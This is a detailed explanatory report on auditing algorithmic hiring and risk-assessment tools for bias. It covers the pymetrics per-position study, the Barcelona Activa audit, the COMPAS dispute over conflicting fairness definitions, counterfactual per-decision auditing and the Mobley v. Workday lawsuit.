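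The researchers' agreement with pymetrics gave the company 30 days to review a paper before publication. Pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto the results. The agreement also barred the researchers from sharing the data and required them to delete it when their access ended. Other researchers therefore can't repeat the calculations unless pymetrics gives them the data too.

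### Earlier audits of the same tool

The tool had already passed at least two audits. In the summer of 2020, pymetrics paid for one by researchers at Northeastern University. The company said it tested every model before use on the game results of more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each group, and used a model only if its lowest impact ratio was at least 0.8. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues confirmed in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that the source code carried out this test. They also fed the software manipulated training data but could not get a biased model past the test.

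The auditors found one weak point. The software did not stop employees from releasing untested models, so the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer. The auditors considered these safeguards adequate.

The audit did not examine whether the games predicted job performance. The company said it later retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but Wilson and colleagues did not verify this. That omission may explain how a tool could pass in 2020 and still produce the gaps that Bommasani and colleagues found, since the people who apply for one job in one city may play the games differently from a balanced sample of past players.

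Northeastern received the money before the auditors delivered their findings, and the auditors kept the right to publish unfavorable results. Wilson writes in *Algorithm Audits* that the lead auditor also signed an agreement not to work for the company's competitors. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. A year later, *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) listed pymetrics among its keywords and called on the conference, which had published the audit, to do more about conflicts of interest than disclose who paid.

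BABL AI audited the tool in 2023 under New York's law and also passed it. The audit pooled 2022 data from employers with a presence in the city and found impact ratios of 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants. The vendor ran the tests, and BABL AI checked the vendor's procedures and some of the data.

These checks seem to have missed a labelling mistake. The audit's table for sex lists 197,821 men, but its table combining sex and race lists 237,416. Swapping the labels for men and women in the second table makes the totals and selection rates consistent between the tables.

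### Results for each position

Bommasani and colleagues also found no adverse impact when they pooled all the applications. They then tested each position separately, following the federal guidelines' job-by-job approach, and counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was significant.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
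|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

If Black applicants to the 82 positions had received recommendations at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have been recommended, an average gap of 29 percentage points. Closing that gap would have raised the pooled rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, slightly above the White rate. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 recommendations out of 115,317 applications.

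Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, describes the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications. The shares of applicants are higher, since 30.7% of Black applicants and 18.5% of Asian applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group.

The study covered 1,746 positions, but the researchers tested only those where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. For Black applicants, this left out 974 positions, more than half, so the 10.6% describes only the positions with enough data.

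Testing so many positions also produces false alarms. If a test is wrong one time in twenty, 772 fair positions will produce about 39 apparent gaps. The researchers reduced this problem with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the results from the strongest evidence to the weakest and sets a threshold for each rank:

$$p_{(k)} \;\leq\; \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

Here *m* is the number of tests, and *p*₍ₖ₎ is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one ranked *k*. With 772 tests, the threshold is 0.000065 for the strongest result and 0.0065 for the hundredth. The method accepts every result down to the last one that meets its threshold. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false alarms.

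Without the correction, the researchers would have found adverse impact against Black applicants in 136 positions (17.6%) and against Asian applicants in 75 (8.5%). They suggest that these higher figures may matter just as much to an enforcement agency, which can choose which employers to investigate. But even the corrected figures may include gaps that arose by chance, because the researchers always compare against the most successful group in each position.

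Only 40.2% of applicants reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected applications because they left out everyone who did not answer and every position with too few answers. They are probably right about the count, but as in New York's audits, the missing answers could make the percentages either too high or too low.

### Differences between occupations

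The paper also gives an average impact ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants, which differs from the pooled ratio of 0.90 because it was calculated differently. For the pooled ratio, the researchers combined all the applications and divided the Black selection rate by the White rate. For the average, they calculated a ratio within each position, using the most successful group there as the comparison, and then averaged the ratios. White applicants have a ratio of 1 by the first method but 0.962 by the second, because they were not the most successful group in every position.

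The table uses the second method. It leaves out 425 positions with no occupation code and 26 in other occupations.

| Type of job | Positions tested | Average impact ratio for Black applicants | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | 8 | 0.65 | 2 |
| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 0.81 | 8 |
| Legal | 11 | 0.82 | 2 |
| Office support | 41 | 0.83 | 3 |
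| Business and finance | 115 | 0.83 | 16 |
| Management | 34 | 0.87 | 5 |
| Sales | 64 | 0.94 | 2 |

Only architecture and engineering has an average below 0.8, and that average comes from just eight positions. Management averages 0.87, yet about one in seven of its positions had adverse impact. Even auditing each occupation separately would therefore have missed most of the affected positions.

### Causes and legal meaning

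These results do not prove that any employer broke the law, because the researchers could not tell whether the scores predicted job performance or whether an equally useful model would have had a smaller gap. US law also may not cover many of the positions. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London.

The study does not explain what caused the gaps. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith that behaviour in the games might be a proxy for race. She also pointed out that the models learned from employers' existing staff, who may not have been very diverse.

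The findings may not apply to software that reads résumés, or to what pymetrics sells now. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment on the study, according to Fortune (2026).

### When pooling misleads and when it helps

A pooled ratio can hide a problem. For example, a tool might screen 100 people from group A and 100 from group B for each of two jobs.

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Lower group's impact ratio |
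|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both jobs pooled | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1 |

Each job has a severe gap between the groups, but the pooled figures look equal. The tool favors group B in job 2, which does not help a member of group B who wanted job 1.

In the pymetrics results, however, only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants, so large gaps rarely ran in opposite directions. More often, hundreds of positions with small gaps or none probably diluted the large ones.

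Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any job. Suppose a tool selects 80% of applicants from every group for job 1 and 20% for job 2. If 80 people from group A apply for job 1 and 20 for job 2, the tool selects 68 of them. If 20 people from group B apply for job 1 and 80 for job 2, it selects 32. The pooled ratio is 0.47, although the tool treated both groups the same in each job.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact for each position. They acknowledge that this may contradict New York's guidance on pooled data, because the city's worked example appears to merge all the employers' records before calculating ratios. An auditor could probably satisfy both by publishing the required tables and adding results for each large position.

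Pooling does have an advantage when samples are small. Suppose a tool selects 15 of 30 men and 11 of 30 women for each of 20 jobs. The ratio is 0.73 every time, but the z statistic is only 1.04, which is too low to be significant, so an auditor who tests each job separately will find no adverse impact. The pooled figures are 300 of 600 men and 220 of 600 women, which give a z of 4.66 and leave little doubt that the tool favours men.

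Small samples are common even at large employers. The average pymetrics position had only about 90 applications from people who reported being Black. The best approach would be to publish separate results for every job with enough applicants and combine the jobs with fewer. For the combined figure, the auditor should compare groups within each job, then average the differences. This prevents a false gap from appearing when groups apply for different jobs, although real gaps in opposite directions could still cancel out.

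### People rejected everywhere

An impact ratio compares groups, so it can't show whether every employer is rejecting the same people. Suppose two employers each reject half of the same 100 applicants. If their decisions are independent, about 25 people will get two rejections. If both employers use the same model, 50 will. The impact ratios could be identical in both cases.

Bommasani and colleagues call this "systemic rejection". Of the people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have got none. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, but that is only about 21 people, because 84% of applicants applied just once.

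Two obvious sources of the overlap are that the vendor reused each person's game results for 330 days and that 42 of its models served more than one employer. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 models and found that every applicant had recommendations from at least 52 of them. Even so, a person would have had to apply to about 25 positions to reduce the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

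Some of these people may simply have been weaker candidates, which the researchers could not measure. They compared their results with the correspondence study of Fortune 500 companies, where rejections were close to independent. But that study used fictional résumés designed to be equally appealing, so one would expect little overlap in rejections.

### An employment agency in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches job seekers with vacancies. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and send employers a shortlist. The audit firm Eticas examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. The audit was part of an EU research project, whose funding limited the audit to bias and fairness.

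*Applied and Filtered* divides the process into seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and search terms.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns the matching profiles.
6. The analyst picks a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides whom to hire.

The agency kept no record of the search terms, the people TalentClue left out or the analysts' reasons for rejecting candidates. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency did not record whether they used those filters. Neither the agency nor the auditor had access to the platform's matching rules. The audit can therefore show that outcomes differed, but not whether the software, the analysts or the mix of candidates caused the difference.

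Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93. The shortlists varied more by type of job.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
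| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were at a disadvantage mainly in full-time and better-paid work. The agency also matched them with vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average than for men. The average was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors, so choice of sector does not fully explain the difference. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points between matching and shortlisting.

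Candidates from other EU countries did much worse than Spanish candidates, with an impact ratio of 0.57, but the auditor could not account for language skills or the recognition of foreign qualifications. Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.30 compared with men, based on 285 people, about ten of whom reached a shortlist. The data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed their records from the data.

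About 24% of the audit's records do not state the candidate's sex, and none contain qualifications, skills or work experience. The salary figures must leave out many records, because men's shortlisting rate in every salary band is below their overall rate of 11.89%. The discard rates are also inconsistent, at 35.4% for men and 36.9% for women but no more than about 13% for any age group.

*Applied and Filtered* argues that an audit under New York's law would have found this system non-discriminatory because overall hiring was nearly equal. This is doubtful, because New York's audits measure whom a tool selects, which may differ from whom an employer hires, and Barcelona's overall shortlisting rates for men and women were far apart in some years. An audit could still have missed the differences by salary and working hours, since the law doesn't require separate results for these.

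### One-off and continuous testing

In 2017, men's shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher than women's. By 2022, the gap was less than 1.3 points. An audit that would have found a serious problem in 2017 might not have found one in 2022. The auditor found no record of anyone changing the system to reduce the gap.

The gap narrowed partly because the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%, perhaps as more people applied for each vacancy. If both groups' rates had halved, the gap would have shrunk from 6.5 points to about 3.3 without any change in the impact ratio. The gap shrank by more than that, and the ratio rose from about 0.69 to 0.87, assuming roughly equal numbers of men and women. The data are not enough to tell whether the agency became fairer or the candidates changed.

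*Applied and Filtered* concludes that employers should monitor fairness continuously as well as auditing periodically. Eticas sells auditing software and could benefit from such a requirement. The Barcelona figures are good evidence against relying on a single audit, but they don't show that yearly audits are too infrequent, since yearly audits would have revealed the same trend. Continuous monitoring would help more when something changes suddenly, such as when a vendor updates its model mid-year.

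Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. A fair tool given 12 independent monthly tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, has a 46% chance of failing at least one. Each month's sample is smaller than a full year's, so real gaps are harder to detect. An employer could deal with both problems by counting results every month but investigating only when a gap persists or becomes very large.

The pymetrics case suggests that it also matters who does the monitoring. The company said it kept testing its models on real applicants, yet Bommasani and colleagues found large gaps in dozens of positions. The company may have replaced some of those models later, but outsiders had no way to check.

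Bana advises employers to test their tools regularly for each position. She told Smith that ideally they should also let a random group of applicants past the first screening and see how they do. This would show whether the tool rejects people who could do the job, which employers can't learn from selection rates alone.

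## The COMPAS dispute: one tool, conflicting measures of fairness

Selection rates show how often a tool picks people from each group, but not whether it picks the right people. An auditor who also knows what later happened to those people can compare the tool's mistakes between groups. But auditors can count mistakes in several ways, and the same tool can look fair by one measure and unfair by another.

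The best-known example is COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold the software, relied on the same records when it replied that COMPAS was racially neutral.

### What each side measured

COMPAS uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from records, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, but it kept the exact calculation secret.

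ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters tested the scores from outside. They used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people assessed before trial, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked whether police arrested them again within two years. They counted both medium and high scores as predictions of a new crime.

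| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Medium or high score | 2,174 of 3,696 (59%) | 854 of 2,454 (35%) |
| Medium or high score, among those not arrested again | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low score, among those arrested again | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Arrested again, among those with a medium or high score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

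ProPublica based its case on the tool's errors. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who were, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

Northpointe pointed to the last row, which shows that a medium or high score was right about 60% of the time for both groups. The company argued that a test that is equally accurate for every group cannot be biased. In *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, Equivant, the company objected that ProPublica's statistics ignored the different rates at which Black and white defendants reoffend.

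Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap in errors. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. A large gap also remained at a higher cutoff than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low.

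Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in how ProPublica had processed its two-year data, so the exact percentages need some caution. But the disagreement doesn't depend on them, because the two sides were using different definitions of fairness.

### Three definitions of fairness

In these definitions, a tool tries to identify people with some property, such as being likely to reoffend or being qualified for a job.

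- **Equal selection rates**, or statistical parity: the tool picks out the same share of each group. New York's impact ratio measures how far a tool departs from this.
- **Equal error rates**: the tool makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group. The false positive rate is the share of people without the property whom the tool wrongly picks out. The false negative rate is the share of people with the property whom it misses.
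- **Equal predictive value**, or predictive parity: among the people the tool picks out, the same share of each group really has the property.

COMPAS had nearly equal predictive value but very unequal error rates. Its selection rates were also unequal. If a low score counts as being selected, because that is the result defendants want, the impact ratio for Black defendants was 0.63.

### Why the definitions conflict

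Chouldechova showed that a simple equation links these quantities within any group:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

Here *FPR* is the false positive rate and *FNR* is the false negative rate. *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the property, and *p*, the base rate, is the share of the whole group who have it.

The equation can be derived by counting people. For COMPAS, the first term is the number of people who reoffend for each person who doesn't. The last term is the share of reoffenders the tool predicts will reoffend, so multiplying the two gives the number of correct predictions of reoffending for each person who doesn't reoffend. The middle term is the number of wrong predictions of reoffending for each correct one. Multiplying by this too gives the number of wrong predictions for each person who doesn't reoffend,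 which is the false positive rate.

In ProPublica's figures, the three terms are 1.06, 0.59 and 0.72 for Black defendants, which gives 45%. For white defendants they are 0.65, 0.69 and 0.52, which gives 23%.

If Northpointe had changed COMPAS so that the predictive value and the false negative rate were the same for both groups, the last two terms would also be the same, but the first would still be 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. The false positive rate for Black defendants would then have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants, unless the tool made no false positives, which would reduce the middle term to zero.

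Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They required that 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend in each group, and likewise for every other score. They also required the two groups to have the same average score among people who go on to reoffend, and the same average among people who don't. A tool can meet all these conditions only if its predictions are perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even coming close requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal rates. The proof also applies to human decisions, so replacing the software with a judge would not remove the conflict.

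A court can still choose which kind of fairness to give up. Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. The predictive value of a high-risk label then stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, so the label no longer meant the same thing for both groups.

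Broward County told ProPublica that it had not changed how it used the scores. In July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against a defendant who had challenged the use of COMPAS in sentencing, and the US Supreme Court declined to review the case a year later, as Criminal Legal News' *Study Indicates Racial Bias Skews Criminality Risk Assessment Tool* reported.

### The same conflict in hiring

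Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job. Half of group A is qualified, but only 30% of group B is.

| | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants selected | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | No |
| Qualified applicants selected | 350 of 500 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | Yes |
| Selected applicants who are qualified | 350 of 500 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | Yes |
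| Unqualified applicants selected | 150 of 500 (30%) | 90 of 700 (12.9%) | No |

The tool passes two tests and fails two. Qualified applicants have the same chance of being recommended in either group, and recommendations are equally reliable for both. But an unqualified applicant from A is more than twice as likely to be recommended as one from B, and B's impact ratio is 0.6, which is the only one of these results that a New York audit would report.

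The ratio would still be 0.6 even if the tool were perfectly accurate, because it would select all 500 qualified people from A and all 300 from B.

The employer could reach 0.8 by selecting 100 more people from B. If it chose them at random from the 700 it had rejected, only about 13 would be qualified, and the qualified share of those selected from B would fall from 70% to 56%. It could find more qualified people by picking the rejected applicants with the highest scores, but using a lower cutoff for one race would expose it to a claim of disparate treatment.

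### Which measure an audit should use

One practical advantage of comparing selection rates is that the auditor doesn't need to know who was qualified. Employers rarely know this about people they turned away. Chouldechova considers the measure well suited to employment and university admissions, where equal proportions may be a goal or a legal requirement, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

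But an employer that picked applicants by tossing a coin would also do well on this measure, with an impact ratio close to 1.

The four-fifths rule has its own problems. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, explain that federal agencies adopted it in 1978 to decide which employers to examine. Their guidelines expressly said it was not meant for resolving individual complaints. The agencies did not ask employers to prove that a test measured anything relevant if it had no adverse impact. Such proof was technically difficult and expensive, so employers had a strong reason to keep the ratio above 0.8.

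Software developers then used the four-fifths rule for a purpose it was never meant to serve. Watkins and colleagues trace how popular fairness toolkits came to include a "disparate impact" metric based on the rule's ratio. A developer who runs this metric may believe it answers a legal question, but it leaves out the employer's justification and the search for alternatives. It also compares minority groups with the majority, rather than comparing every group with the most successful one as the original rule does. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the documentation for one such toolkit, now warns users about misuse of the rule.

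A ratio becomes less informative when developers design a model to meet it. Raghavan and Kim warn that developers can game the ratio and that the test data may not resemble the real applicants. For example, the pymetrics tool's models passed a four-fifths test on past players before release but still produced large gaps among applicants for some jobs.

Supporters of equal error rates care most about the people a tool misjudges. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who helped develop this approach, told ProPublica that without equal error rates, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. In hiring, the most serious error is to reject someone who could do the job. An auditor can measure how often this happens only by finding out how rejected applicants would have performed, for example by letting a random sample of them through.

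A third view is that auditors should ask whether the tool measures what the job requires, the question that Burrows considers central to civil rights law. According to Chouldechova, specialists in educational and psychological testing take a related approach and call a test free of predictive bias if the same score means the same thing in every group. The tool in the hiring example does well by this standard, because a recommended applicant from either group has a 70% chance of being qualified.

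But equal predictive value is not enough by itself. If the employer randomly threw away half of the applications from the 300 people the tool had selected from B, about 70% of the remaining 150 would still be qualified, so predictive value would stay equal. But the employer would now be selecting only 35% of B's qualified applicants, compared with 70% of A's. An audit that checked only predictive value would miss this open discrimination.

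### When the base rate is in doubt

All the measures except selection rates depend on a record of who reoffended or who was qualified, and that record may reflect discrimination. Laurel Eckhouse, a researcher quoted by Criminal Legal News, objected that risk scores rely on data that the criminal justice system collects. If police are more likely to arrest a Black offender than a white one for the same crime, arrest data will exaggerate the difference in base rates.

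Chouldechova acknowledged as a key limitation that many of the people who appear not to have reoffended may have avoided arrest. According to FBI figures in her paper, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch one group more often than another, every comparison of errors could mislead.

The same problem can arise in hiring if "qualified" means rated well by a supervisor. Suppose that 500 people in group B are really qualified, as in group A, but because of biased ratings, only 300 of them count as qualified. The tool selects 210 of those 300. If it treats the other 200 like the rest of the people rated unqualified, it selects about 26 of them. In total, it selects 236 of group B's 500 qualified applicants, or 47%, while the audit reports 70%.

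Defenders of these measures can reply that a flawed record doesn't prove the true base rates are equal. Groups may differ in training or experience, perhaps because of discrimination earlier in life, and an employer still has to find people who can do the work. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, a 2018 paper on four common fairness tests, sets out possible assumptions behind each. An auditor who insists on equal selection rates assumes either that the groups are equally qualified or that any difference in qualifications should not count.

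Both arguments are sound, so the answer depends on evidence about the particular record. An employer could ask assessors to mark samples of work without knowing the applicants' race or sex. If the gap between the groups nearly disappeared in these marks, the employer would have good reason to distrust the supervisors' ratings. If it stayed the same, the objection would be weaker, though the work samples might favour people who had better training.

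### Auditing one decision at a time

All of these measures compare groups, so a rejected applicant cannot use them to find out whether race or sex changed the result. Individual fairness requires a tool to treat similar people similarly, but someone has to decide which people are similar. Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group. Testing this fully is difficult because a person's sex, for example, may have affected their education and career.

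*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, August 2026) tries a simpler test. The auditor runs an applicant through the tool and records the score. They then change the protected traits, and any close stand-ins for them, to those of the favoured group and run the tool again. If the decision changes, the method flags it for a person to review.

Barach had no access to a commercial hiring tool and instead trained models on two public datasets. The main one contains US census records, and Barach used an income above $50,000 to represent advancing to the next stage of hiring. The model used sex, race and age, so it was biased by design. Changing these traits reversed 8.0% of its decisions. Only 0.9% were "harmed" decisions, meaning rejections that became acceptances.

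The method ranks decisions by how far the score moved. Given a randomly chosen reversed decision and a randomly chosen unaffected one, it ranked the reversed decision higher 96.3% of the time, compared with 67.2% for a ranking based only on group membership. Reviewing the top 5% of decisions would have found 55% of the harmed applicants, compared with 6% using the group membership ranking. The advantage shrinks if the auditor wants to find nearly all the harmed applicants. Finding 90% of them would require reviewing 54% of all decisions, compared with 64% using group membership.

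The study defines a biased decision as one that changes when the traits change, which is almost the same thing the method measures. The 96.3% figure therefore doesn't show how well the method would find discrimination established in another way.

Correcting the flagged decisions did not equalise outcomes either. The impact ratio for women rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which the study treats as merit but which differ between men and women. The reported figures also imply that reversing every flagged decision would have cut the share of people accepted from 12.8% to about 6.6%. Most reversals turned acceptances into rejections, which is odd for a method that gives everyone the traits of the favoured group.

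In the second dataset, from COMPAS, the method flagged only 2.7% of decisions, although the impact ratio was 0.645. Correcting those decisions raised the ratio to just 0.703. Most of the gap came from factors the study counted as legitimate, such as earlier offences. An auditor using this method could therefore find little wrong with a model that clearly fails the four-fifths rule.

An auditor also has to decide how large a change in score deserves attention. Barach reports that a threshold tuned on one set of data "transferred poorly" to another, but gives no figures. Each employer would need to set its own threshold using local data, and two auditors could reasonably choose different ones. The method is probably most useful for its stated purpose, deciding which rejections a person should review.

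### What a law has to specify

The employer and a rejected applicant from group B could agree on every number in the hiring example and still disagree about whether the tool is fair. To settle the dispute, a law would have to specify which measure of fairness applies. If that measure depends on who is qualified, the law would also have to specify what evidence of qualification is acceptable and who must collect it.

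Next, the law would have to define the comparison, because the result can change with the choice of reference group and with whether the auditor examines one job or the whole company. It would also need a threshold and a rule for small samples. New York's law specifies selection rates and a reference group but sets no threshold.

Finally, the law has to specify what follows from a bad result. It could ban the tool or require the employer to justify it. The second option, which disparate-impact law already uses, removes the need to choose a single measure of fairness. In the hiring example, the employer would have to justify the tool because of the ratio of 0.6, and the equal predictive value would be part of that justification.

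That approach relies on detailed standards for judging an employer's defence. The 1978 guidelines contain many of them, but the EEOC plans to withdraw its version, including the four-fifths rule and the instructions for validating a test. Other federal agencies could continue to apply the guidelines, according to the National Law Review. A state or city that wants audits to settle disputes may have to write its own standards.

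## Enforcement through discrimination law: Workday, Earnest and California's rules

New York's Local Law 144 penalises an employer for a missing audit, even if its hiring software is fair. General discrimination law requires no audit, but rejected applicants or a state attorney general can sue a company over the outcomes its software produces. Either side can then use an audit as evidence, or the company may agree to regular testing as part of a settlement.

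Giving a software score slightly less weight can exempt a company from New York's bias audit law, but not from discrimination law. However, whoever brings a discrimination case has to prove that the software caused a disparity, and the companies hold most of the data.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications, and its customers reportedly include two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

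Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and that every employer turned him down, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He says he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. His résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could reveal his race. At this stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true and decide only whether they made a plausible case.

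Workday argued that federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, not software vendors. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent, because the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. An outside company becomes an employer's agent when the employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. Lin held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this, and she found no basis in the statutes for treating software differently from a human agent.

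Lin also gave the hypothetical example of a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who used the tool without knowing this would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

Under this theory, the vendor is not liable if the employer chooses the criteria and the software merely applies them, as a spreadsheet does when an employer sorts it by age. Liability therefore depends on whether the vendor's software makes judgments of its own.

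Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. She also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it does not find workers for employers.

### The age claim and its 15,000 plaintiffs

Under the federal age discrimination law, people in similar situations can sue together in a "collective" if each opts in. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley to invite others to join. The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 24, 2020, and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. They qualify only if the employer received that result or the software rejected them automatically.

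Workday objected that employers can turn off its AI features, that the effects would vary between employers, and that some applicants were unqualified. It added that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason not to tell people about the case, and that the central question, whether the system disadvantages people over 40, was the same for everyone.

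She also accepted that the plaintiffs could try to prove an overall disparity even if some employers showed none. Pooling results can hurt the plaintiffs by hiding large gaps in particular jobs, as in the pymetrics study, but it can also help them by making a small gap statistically significant. With 100,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 52.5% and 58.3%, the impact ratio is a reassuring 0.90, but the z statistic is about 26, and courts tend to give the z statistic more weight.

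In early 2026, Workday argued that the age law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Lin rejected this argument on March 6. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing considers it weak because applicants have brought such cases for years. But two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have accepted it, so Workday could raise it again on appeal.

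### The fight over the evidence

The plaintiffs asked for Workday's internal bias tests. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused because attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected the tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice and that the company had not given the data to a regulator. Favro notes in *AI Governance* that Beeler did accept that the tests had "probative value".

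Workday had also advertised its testing in a public fact sheet. Beeler ruled that the fact sheet did not waive the privilege, because the company had not relied on the tests in court. Lin upheld the decision on June 24, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from a law firm that mainly represents employers.

Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that the customers own the data under their contracts, and Beeler found that Workday had no right to obtain it on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data. She did order Workday to hand over its federal reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools in its hiring.

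The plaintiffs asked Lin in September to certify classes for the other claims too. On November 10, Workday opposed this and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its main arguments:

- Two different companies built the three features in dispute, and each customer decides whether and how to use them.
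- There is no evidence that the software scored most of the people who joined.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained does not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

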